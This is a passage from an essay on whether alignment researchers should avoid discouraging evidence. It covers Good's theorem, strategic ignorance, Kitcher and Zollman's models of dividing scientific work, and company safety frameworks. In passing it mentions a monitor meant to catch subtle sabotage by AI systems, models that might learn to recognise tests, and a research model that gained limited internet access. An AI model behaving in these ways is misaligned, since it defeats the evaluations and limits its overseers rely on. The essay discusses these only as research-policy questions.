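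The rule about evidence already covers a researcher who ignores her knowledge that her tests were easy. That knowledge is part of her evidence, so she isn't entitled to 31 percent. Salow acknowledges that people often neglect how their evidence was selected. Kwon, Murdock and Vautrey (2019) report preliminary results from an experiment on biased information sources, in which people used their choice of source to reach beliefs they preferred. But a researcher who never runs the subtle test, and remembers that she hasn't, is harder to criticise.

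### Good's theorem

One criticism is that she is throwing away something useful. The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects the evidence behind it. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for an ideal agent. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to earlier writers, including Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a similar argument in 1931.

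Suppose Ines has to choose among several actions and can first run a test. Let f(j, k) be the expected value of taking action j when the result is k, multiplied by the chance of that result. Without the test, she has to pick one action for all the results, so the best she can do is max over j of Σₖ f(j, k). With the test, she can pick the best action for each result, which is worth Σₖ max over j of f(j, k). The value with the test can't be smaller, since she could ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if some result would make a different action better.

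For example, she might be considering a project that takes 3 units of effort and produces a benefit worth 10 of those units if it succeeds. The project's chance of success (not the whole field's) is either 0.75 or 0.27, and she thinks these equally likely. If she goes ahead without finding out which it is, the expected value is 0.51 × 10 − 3 = 2.1. If she finds out first, she does the project only when the chance is 0.75, so the expected value is 0.5 × (0.75 × 10 − 3) = 2.25. If the lower chance were 0.4 instead of 0.27, the project would be worth doing either way, and finding out first wouldn't change the expected value.

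The theorem assumes that the test is free, that Ines updates correctly on the result, and that running the test doesn't affect the chance of success. This last assumption could fail if the model under test learned to recognise tests. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The assumption that matters most for the optimism dilemma is that Ines will do what she now thinks best when the time comes to act.

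### When evidence weakens resolve

People often plan to do something unpleasant next month and then put it off when the month arrives. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) model a person with such preferences who is deciding how much to consume of something that may harm them later. The person can learn how harmful it is by taking free samples of information. In some equilibria, they stop learning at certain levels of belief, because what they learned might lead them to consume in ways they would now regret. Carrillo and Mariotti call this strategic ignorance and show that in these equilibria the person is better off at every stage of life than if they had learned everything.

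*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) applies the idea to effort. In its model, a person plans a task, later decides whether to do it, and gets the reward later still. While planning, the person weighs the effort and the reward evenly because both are in the future. When the time comes to work, the effort is immediate, so the person gives it more weight.

Suppose Ines plans a project in the spring for the autumn, with the same cost of 3 and payoff of 10. In the spring she thinks it worth doing if its chance of success is above 0.3. In the autumn she will discount the payoff to 0.6 of its value, or 6, and will work only if the chance is above 0.5. In the spring she could use a free test to learn whether the chance is 0.75 or lower.

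If the lower figure is 0.4 and she skips the test, her estimate in the autumn is 0.575, so she does the work. Judged in the spring, skipping the test is worth 2.75. If she takes the test and gets the bad result, she won't work in the autumn, although in the spring she would have wanted to. Taking the test is therefore worth only 2.25. If the lower figure is 0.27, she would have wanted in the spring to quit after a bad result anyway, so taking the test is better.

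| Lower chance | Resolve in the autumn | Value of staying uninformed | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Full | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.4 | Weak | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.27 | Full | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 0.27 | Weak | 2.10 | 2.25 |

Ignorance helps Ines only if the lower figure is between 0.3 and 0.5, where the project is worth doing but she wouldn't do it. It can also hurt her. If the lower figure were 0.2, her uninformed estimate would be 0.475, which is too low to get her working, so she would gain nothing by staying uninformed and 2.25 by learning. Bénabou and Tirole conclude more generally that people whose confidence is already too low to motivate them should seek out feedback, because it can only help. So if a researcher is already struggling to go in to work, the model doesn't justify avoiding critics for fear that they will make it worse.

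Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who can't avoid bad news but can try to forget it. A person in their model allows for this tendency, which makes good news less encouraging. Suppose Ines took the test, with a lower figure of 0.4, and always managed to forget a bad result. In the autumn, she would learn nothing from remembering no bad result, and her estimate would be 0.575 even if the result had been good, when an accurate memory would have given her 0.75. Darwin, whom they quote, made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

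In the case where ignorance is beneficial, Ines believes only what her evidence supports. Her estimate of 0.575 is exactly right given that she hasn't run the test, and she doesn't let the value of the work raise it. She lets practical reasons decide whether to run an experiment, which the separation view permits. If skipping the test is wrong, it must violate some norm other than the requirement that beliefs fit the evidence.

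Committing to a plan in advance may be a better remedy than ignorance. If Ines could bind herself in the spring to work in the autumn unless the chance was below 0.3, she could take the test and do as well as an agent with full resolve, who never does worse by learning. Strategic ignorance is therefore a second-best policy for people who can't find a better way to make themselves stick to a plan.

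### Is there a duty to gather evidence?

Most philosophers who accept epistemic norms for belief deny that there are any for gathering evidence. Even Kelly, whose hybrid account counts sensible inquiry as part of intellectual rationality, calls the reasons for gathering evidence instrumental. Flores and Woodard, in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, disagree. Their main argument is:

1. If we have a legitimate practice of epistemically criticising people for how they do something, that is a reason to think epistemic norms apply to it.
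2. We have a legitimate practice of epistemically criticising people for how they gather evidence.
3. So we have reason to think that epistemic norms apply to gathering evidence.

To tell epistemic criticism from other kinds, they look at whether people lose trust in what someone believes. If a friend lies to you, you may blame them, but you won't think they are worse at working out what is true. Suppose Claire gets all her nutrition news from one website that promotes fad diets, and she believes its advice to add coconut oil to coffee. Even if the advice happens to be sound, you would rely on her less about nutrition once you knew where she got it.

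Flores and Woodard also discuss a case from Nick Hughes that is similar to Ines's. Levi is afraid that his teammates don't like him, so he unconsciously looks for evidence that they do and avoids evidence that they don't. His beliefs may fit the evidence he has. But people who knew how he had collected it would trust him less about his popularity, and Flores and Woodard think those people would be right to criticise him.

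An evidentialist might reply that Claire and Levi are failing to respond to evidence they already have that their sources are one-sided. This is plausible for anyone who knows how they chose their sources. But Flores and Woodard point out that someone who has spent years in a bubble may have no such evidence. They also think evidentialists can accept their norm. The rule that people should believe what their evidence supports doesn't exclude rules about what evidence to get.

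Lost trust alone doesn't show that someone violated a norm. You would also stop relying on a broken thermometer, which hasn't violated one. Flores and Woodard deal with cases like this by adding that lost trust counts as criticism only if it comes with a judgement that the person is at fault. But then lost trust can't settle the question for someone who doubts that gathering too little evidence is an epistemic fault. Thorstad, for example, could say that Claire is unreliable and that her mistake, if she made one, was practical.

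Their norm is also weaker than an opponent of strategic ignorance might hope. They compare it to a duty that other considerations can outweigh and that people can fulfil in many ways, as with giving to charity. Ines could accept that she has some duty to run the subtle test and say that her need to keep working outweighs it. They don't offer a rule for how much evidence is enough, but they do explain that she gives up some of her claim to other people's trust by avoiding the test. If she told the company that the project had a 57.5 percent chance of success and that she had declined a free test that would have given her more evidence, the company would be right to rely on her less.

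### Acting on faith

Refusing to look for more evidence isn't always a failing. A man who hires a private investigator to check that his wife is faithful shows a lack of faith in her, even if he thinks she almost certainly is. *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (Buchak, 2012) builds an account of faith on examples like this. On Buchak's account, people who have faith in a claim take a risk on it, and they prefer to commit to that risk before seeing more evidence rather than decide afterward.

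Faith in this sense doesn't require an inflated credence. Ann and Erin may both be 90 percent confident that Dan can keep a secret. If Ann tells him her secret right away, while Erin first asks someone else whether he is trustworthy, only Ann acts on faith. Buchak assumes that people should proportion their beliefs to their evidence, so her account seems to fit naturally with the separation view.

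She doesn't think faith is always rational, though. The person must be confident enough in the claim to make the risk worth taking. They must also have some reason not to wait, such as what would be lost by delaying, and it helps if any evidence against the claim is likely to be inconclusive. Otherwise Good's theorem applies, and looking at the evidence first is at least as good as not looking.

These conditions are hard to meet with a low credence. In an example with Buchak's payoffs, a risky project is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a safe one is worth 1 either way. Suppose Ines can first run a test that she would pass 80 percent of the time if the risky project will succeed and 20 percent of the time if it won't. If her credence in success is 90 percent, the test is worth nothing, because she would choose the risky project even after failing it. At 30 percent the test is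 worth 0.02, so almost any delay would outweigh that gain. At 15 percent it is worth 0.41, more than a quarter of the risky project's expected value of 1.5. Ines therefore has most reason to look for more evidence when the project is a long shot, which is the kind of project the optimism dilemma is about.

Buchak also thinks standard decision theory is too narrow, because people may reasonably give the worst outcomes more weight than they would get in an average. On her alternative theory, even free evidence can be worth declining. This again applies mainly to people who are already confident of a claim. A misleading result could lead them to give up something that would have worked, and if they are averse to that risk, they can rationally prefer not to look.

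Faith is also useful in long projects. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, argues that it lets people carry out risky plans they might otherwise abandon, because they stay committed to acting on a claim when evidence against it turns up. As with six-month reviews, Ines wouldn't have to avoid bad news in the meantime, because Buchak's condition is that her decision to continue doesn't depend on it. A Christian who already goes to church every week can study the historical evidence for the resurrection to persuade others, and still have faith. Likewise, Ines could run the subtle test, tell the company the result and carry on until her next review.

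This seems better than strategic ignorance, since she keeps the commitment and the company gets the evidence. But it is also more demanding. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, she stays ignorant in the spring because she expects to give up in the autumn if she gets bad news. Someone who could keep Buchak's kind of commitment wouldn't need to stay ignorant.

### What people do when they can avoid evidence

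Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025), in *More effort with less pay*, tested whether people work better when they don't know their pay rate. People had an hour to type strings of 60 random characters backwards, with an equal chance of earning €1 or €0.10 per correct string. Some could choose to learn their rate before starting or only afterwards. About a third chose to wait, and they did better than those who found out first. People whom the researchers kept uninformed also did better than people whom they told, so the difference wasn't just due to more motivated people choosing ignorance.

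Another group knew they would get a fixed €0.55, the average of the two rates. The uninformed people had the same expected pay but performed better than this group, and about as well as people with a fixed rate of €0.80. If expected pay alone determined effort, they were working as if they had a 78 percent chance of the high rate, though they knew it was 50 percent.

Huck and colleagues think optimistic beliefs explain this better than the models of Carrillo and Mariotti and of Bénabou and Tirole, in which ignorance motivates people without distorting their beliefs. They inferred the optimism from how hard people worked, and they think very high pay may also have made some people perform worse under pressure. If they are right about the optimism, people who avoid evidence may get some of their motivation from ordinary wishful thinking. The rule about evidence forbids wishful thinking, so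 a researcher who followed it strictly would find ignorance less motivating than those people did.

People may also use ignorance to escape their plans instead of keeping them. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of people ignored free information about calories. As a result, those most at risk ate significantly more. The proposed explanation is that not knowing about the harm lets people enjoy themselves without guilt. A researcher who avoids the subtle test may find it hard to tell whether she is protecting a plan she made carefully in the spring or avoiding the tedious work of switching to another method.

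People can also influence what they learn by choosing when to stop gathering information. Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, studied people who could benefit themselves by doing something that might harm others. They were more likely to keep gathering information when what they had seen so far indicated harm than when it indicated none. Researchers do much the same when they rerun a failed experiment but accept a successful one straight away.

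Wanting good news doesn't always distort people's beliefs. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested how people processed good and bad news about matters such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. On average, they didn't lean towards the good news. The results rule out an effect even a third as large as those for politics and people's own performance. The likelihood that alignment will succeed is partly like cancer survival, something people hope for but mostly can't influence. When Ines judges whether her own method works, she is doing something much more like judging her own performance, so she should be more suspicious of her optimism about her method than about the field.

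### When others rely on the estimate

So far only Ines has lost from her ignorance, but the company can lose from it too. Suppose the company is deciding whether to build a backup system, which would cost 50 and prevent a loss of 100 if her project failed. At her uninformed estimate of 57.5 percent, the expected loss without the backup is 42.5, so the company doesn't build it. If she took the test and shared the result, the company would skip the backup after a good result, with an expected loss of 25, and pay 50 for it after a bad one. Its expected cost would average 37.5. Her ignorance therefore costs the company 5 in expectation, ten times the 0.5 she gains from it, even though her estimate is honest.

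Some experimental evidence suggests that private choices about information can harm others. Innocenti and Rohde (2025), in *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, asked a large sample of people in Germany to contribute to a public good whose value was uncertain, and found that selective exposure to information reduced what they gave. Chen and Heese, however, found no evidence that the selfish search for good news left others worse off. So the harm depends on the situation, and there is no reason to assume that it will always be small in decisions about releasing a powerful AI system.

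Ines can correct for a biased search because she knows how she searched, but outsiders who hear only the favorable result can't. Suppose the monitor fails two subtle tests and passes a third. If the runs are independent, Ines's credence that it is reliable should fall from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. A regulator who also starts from 10 percent but hears only that the monitor passed a subtle test should, given that evidence, raise their credence to 31 percent.

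This suggests the norm that the separation view is missing. People who give others an estimate should either look for readily available evidence that could change the recipients' decisions, or tell the recipients what they haven't examined and how they chose the evidence they did examine. An engineer who certifies a bridge has this kind of duty. Flores and Woodard would probably count the duty to look as epistemic. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that all norms of inquiry are practical can still accept it, because the people who rely on the estimate have so much at stake.

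The norm doesn't apply to a researcher nobody relies on. If Ines were working alone on an idea only she would use, and had no better way to stay motivated, she might sensibly put off a discouraging test. The separation view would have to allow this, unless Flores and Woodard are right that she has a duty to look for evidence even then. But few alignment researchers are in that position for long, since they publish results, advise on releases and compete for money that could go to other projects.

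She might ask a colleague to run the test and report only to the company. Organisational safeguards of this kind take the choice of evidence away from her. The company would get its 5, and she would keep her 0.5 as long as she didn't learn the result. But if she knew that the company would build a backup only after a bad result, she would learn the result as soon as she saw whether it had built one.

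## Does a research field need some overconfident members?

Keeping Ines's optimism out of the company's decisions is sensible if the optimism does no good, but perhaps a field needs a few overconfident members. If everyone reads the same evidence correctly and works on whichever approach looks best, they will all work on the same approach, and nobody will find out whether another was better.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) illustrates this with the phlogiston theory of burning. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory in 1774, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If all chemists had worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched as soon as they heard the result. Anyone running chemistry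 as a whole would have wanted some of them to switch more slowly.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift even though calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit's choice was irrational.

### Zollman's model

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a computer model in which stubbornness helps a group of scientists. It is another bandit problem, and it works like this:

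1. The scientists choose between two methods without knowing how often either succeeds. The true rates are almost the same, such as 0.5 and 0.499.
2. Each scientist begins as if she had already seen α successes and β failures with each method, so her estimate of its success rate is α/(α + β).
3. In every round, she uses the method with the higher estimate 1,000 times.
4. She adds her own results, and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, to her totals for that method.
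5. After 10,000 rounds, the group has succeeded if everyone is using the better method.

The third step causes the problem, because scientists learn about a method only when somebody uses it. Suppose a scientist working alone estimates that method A succeeds 25 percent of the time and method B 75 percent, when the true rates are 80 and 75 percent. She will use method B, find that it works as well as she expected, and never discover that method A is better.

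A group can make the same mistake. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the better method can lead them all to abandon it at once, much as one influential study led doctors to abandon the bacterial theory of ulcers. Zollman found that groups were slower but more reliable when each scientist saw the results of only two colleagues.

Strong initial opinions can also protect a group by prolonging disagreement, provided the disagreement eventually ends. Suppose two scientists both estimate a method's success rate at 0.55, but one holds that estimate as if she had seen 4 trials and the other as if she had seen 7,000. After 480 successes in 1,000 trials, the first lowers her estimate to 0.48 and the second only to 0.54. When Zollman gave scientists opinions as strong as the second one's, the groups that shared all their results became the most reliable, because they kept testing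 both methods until they had enough evidence to choose. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) ran the simulations with a wider range of parameter values and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the group is small, each round produces little data, and the methods are nearly equally good. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the benefit was below 2 percentage points when the methods' success rates differed by 0.01, and there was no benefit when they differed by 0.025. With 100 scientists and Zollman's tiny difference, well-connected groups chose correctly 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while poorly connected groups always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds.

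These simulations varied how much scientists communicated, not how stubborn they were, so they don't refute the result about strong opinions. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest stubborn or exploratory scientists as a better remedy than secrecy, since everyone can then use all the data. They also found that scientists need some temporary diversity in every model they discuss.

Alignment research could well be hard in the relevant sense, because the field is small and its tests are often ambiguous. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model.

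### Exploring without believing

In Zollman's model, scientists always use the method they think is best, so stubborn belief is one of the few things that can keep anyone working on an unpopular method. The separation view instead allows someone to work on an approach she considers inferior.

*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, presents a model in which rules for belief and rules for choosing work can vary separately. The simulated scientists share opinions as well as data. "Steadfast" scientists ignore other people's opinions, while "conciliatory" ones either move to the average opinion or become less sure of their own. The researchers combined each of these responses with three rules for choosing work and ran every combination 1,000 times for groups of 3 to 12 scientists.

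When scientists always worked on the option they thought best, steadfast groups did significantly better than conciliatory ones. Conciliatory scientists quickly came to agree, so they all tested the same option and were easily misled. But when scientists tried the other option at random, in an average of just one round out of 200, steadfast and conciliatory groups did equally well.

Under the third rule, scientists switched only after the rival had looked better for a set number of rounds. Steadfast groups still had an advantage when the wait was 10 rounds. With a wait of 50 rounds, steadfast groups of ten chose correctly 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent for conciliatory groups of the same size. So reluctance to switch only partly replaced diversity of opinion, while a little deliberate exploration replaced it fully.

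This is encouraging for the separation view, but steadfast scientists aren't overconfident in the way the optimism dilemma requires. They disregard their colleagues' opinions but still update correctly on everyone's data, so the model provides no support for ignoring the data too.

### Rational groups and irrational members

A more general argument for tolerating overconfidence is that what makes an individual rational may differ from what makes a group rational. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) prove two theorems that support this. They call a strategy for choosing work convergent in isolation if a scientist using it alone would, in the long run, become practically certain to choose the best option. They apply a similar standard to groups whose members share results.

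According to one theorem, strategies can meet this standard when a researcher works alone but fail it in a group. Suppose Ines, working alone, picks a project at random with probability 1/n in month n, and otherwise picks the kind that has worked best so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never permanently stops exploring. If she instead cuts the probability to 1/n² because she also sees two colleagues' results, she can expect to make only about 1.6 random choices, however long she works. If her colleagues do the same, all three may settle on a poor approach.

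By the other theorem, strategies that fail when scientists work alone can succeed when they work as a group. For example, suppose each scientist has a favourite option, which she tries with probability 1/n in round n, and otherwise she uses whichever option has the best record. Alone, she may never try the best option. But if every option is somebody's favourite, each is tried often enough to be judged fairly, and the whole group learns which is best.

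The theorems are about what scientists do, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues say they aren't modelling psychological states. A scientist could keep returning to her favourite while correctly believing that it is probably worse, so the theorems don't show that a field needs people who believe in their favourites more than the evidence warrants.

The theorems are also limited because they describe what happens eventually, and alignment researchers may not have that long. In addition, individual success does guarantee group success under a more demanding standard, which requires each scientist's strategy to find the best option whatever her colleagues do.

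Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about claims that real groups owe their success to irrational members. They look at information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see earlier choices, and argue that behaviour that seems irrational there can be understood as cooperation.

### Dividing the work

On the separation view, a field can give different work to people who share the same credences. Kitcher provides a way to calculate how the field should divide the work. Suppose twenty researchers can work on two approaches to alignment, at most one of which is viable. They all agree that the first is viable with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2. If an approach is viable, n people working on it will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

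If all twenty work on the first approach, they have a 0.6 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 0.527 chance of success. If five of them move to the second, the chance is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁵) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.558

The split is better because extra people contribute less and less. The twentieth person on the first approach adds only 0.8 percentage points, while the first person on the second adds 2. In general, the best number to assign to the first approach is

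n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the approaches are viable, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra workers. Here k is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so n is about 15.2. A field of eleven or fewer people should put everyone on the first approach.

Nobody has to be overconfident for this to work. All twenty researchers can give the second approach a probability of 0.2, and five can still work on it because the first already has plenty of people. Kitcher considers this answer and points out that someone working alone would have little reason to pursue the theory she thinks is worse. Pursuing it starts to look rational only once she takes her colleagues into account.

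Five people who wrongly thought the second approach was better would produce the same split. But a field that relies on mistakes can't control how many people make them. If ten people were overconfident about the second approach, the chance of success would fall to 0.521, slightly worse than if everyone had followed the crowd. The overconfident people would also give bad advice about whether a system was safe to release.

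The benefit of splitting depends heavily on how the approaches are related. Kitcher assumes that they can't both succeed, to keep the algebra simple, and says that dropping this assumption leads to qualitatively similar conclusions. That is true here, but the numbers change a lot:

| Researchers on first approach | Researchers on second approach | Chance of success if at most one is viable | Chance of success if viability is independent |
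|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| 19 | 1 | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 55.8% | 51.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 52.1% | 47.0% |

If the approaches are independent, moving one person helps by about 0.2 points and moving five does harm. A field therefore gains most from a second approach that would work where the first would fail. Two methods that both need AI systems to reason in readable text offer much less protection than you would expect from their different names.

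People may still work harder on an approach they believe in. In the example, splitting the field is better than putting everyone on the first approach only if the five people on the second each do at least 55 percent as much work as a normal researcher. If they did 83 percent as much, like the discouraged searchers in the *Where's Waldo?* experiment, the field's chance of success would be 54.7 percent, and the split would keep about two thirds of its benefit.

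### Who would take the less likely approach?

Researchers may care about their careers as well as the field. Kitcher supposes there is a prize for solving the problem, and that everyone who worked on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. He shows that ambitious researchers can then divide the work better than researchers who each follow the evidence to the most promising approach.

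This depends on how quickly an approach's chance of success rises as researchers are added. When all twenty researchers are on the first approach, each has a 2.6 percent chance of winning the prize. Anyone who moved to the second would have a 2 percent chance, so nobody moves, although a move would help the field. But if each researcher had a 50 percent chance of solving a viable approach, instead of 10 percent, ambition would lead to a stable split, with 15 on the first approach and 5 on the second. The field would then have a 79.4 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone stayed on the first.

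In the original example, a prize about twice as large for the second approach would be enough to produce the best split. Each of the fifteen people on the first approach and the five on the second would then do worse by switching.

Sometimes an approach needs several people to make any progress, so one person who switches to it alone will achieve almost nothing. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help in these cases by moving a whole team at once.

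Science already has a kind of prize system, the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this rule is especially good at distributing researchers among programmes in some situations. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon disagree. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project, Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave in qualitatively different ways when two of the main assumptions are slightly weakened.

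Alignment researchers mostly work for salaries, so an employer or funder can pay five people to work on the second approach. That won't be enough if promotions go to people whose methods succeed, because the five will probably produce only a good negative result. Their employer has to reward them for running a decisive test, whether or not the method works.

### Portfolios in alignment research

In March 2023 Anthropic described its safety research as a portfolio covering three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a major scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's role would be to collect evidence of this and raise the alarm.

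This applies the separation view's answer inside a company. People can prepare for a scenario without thinking it is the most likely one. The scenarios are also mutually exclusive, and dividing the work helps most when they are.

Anthropic's staff have since described narrower priorities. Leike's plan to automate alignment research and the interpretability team's shift towards work with quicker benefits both seem best suited to the intermediate scenario, although tools for catching misaligned behaviour could also provide the evidence needed to raise an alarm. Without figures for how many people work on each scenario, outsiders can't judge whether the company's division of staff fits its credences.

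Public funders can cover approaches that companies neglect. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and invited proposals from fields as different as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public body, had already committed £59 million to a programme that aims to make AI safe using mathematical guarantees. Even such a narrow programme can make the field more diverse if few others fund the same approach.

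### Keeping commitment apart from safety judgments

Dividing the work creates teams committed to their own approaches, and their members may also have to say whether a system is safe. They will tend to be too optimistic, even without self-deception. Suppose the twenty researchers form honest but imperfect estimates of the second approach's chances, and the five with the highest estimates volunteer to work on it. A company that asks only those five will get an inflated estimate.

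A company could instead ask people outside the project, who haven't volunteered for the approach and whose careers don't depend on it. But outsiders can share a mistaken theory, like the observers who overestimated how much optimism would improve people's scores. Companies should therefore record outside estimates and score their accuracy. That is feasible for a question such as whether a monitor will catch 70 percent of subtle sabotage by June, but a score for "Will researchers solve alignment in time?" may arrive too late to be useful.

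Setting stopping conditions in advance makes it harder for a committed team to explain away bad news. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this idea to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

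This system came under pressure in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs.

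A company may have good reasons to revise a rule when first applying it, since it may only then discover what the rule left out. But this is also when the company has the most to gain from a weaker rule. One remedy would be to let revisions tighten the limits on the current model but loosen them only for later models.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop work when it wants to. But it was a response to an incident, so it is little evidence that a threshold set in advance would stop a company that wanted to continue.

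Negative results help researchers decide when to move to another approach, and they let outsiders interpret the positive results. Suppose five laboratories each run the subtle sabotage test on their own version of Ines's monitor, and either all the versions are reliable or none is. As before, a reliable monitor has an 80 percent chance of passing and an unreliable one has a 20 percent chance. If the laboratories publish only passes, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will report a pass even if the monitors are unreliable. A regulator who starts at 10 percent credence that the monitors are reliable, and who knows about the unpublished tests, should rise to only 14 percent on hearing that at least one laboratory's monitor passed. A pass on a single test would support 31 percent.

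The priority rule may help to spread researchers across approaches, but Romero (2017) argues that it also systematically discourages replication, because the rewards go to whoever finds a result first. Funders could pay for replications directly or make the final part of a grant depend on publishing the result, good or bad.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those industries would be difficult. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before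 a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

Safety cases could help keep commitment and judgment apart, because a team has to defend a specific claim and its enthusiasm doesn't count as evidence. But the people who write the argument usually want it to succeed. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An alignment team that already believes in its method could make the same mistake, so the company should pay someone else to look for what the team has missed.

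There seems to be no direct evidence that any of these four practices makes alignment researchers' safety judgments more accurate. The case for them rests on models, experience in other industries and common sense. A funder with 100 projects could test one of the practices by requiring a random half of the projects to set stopping conditions in advance. After three years, it could compare how long each group spent on failing approaches and how often each abandoned something that another team later got to work.
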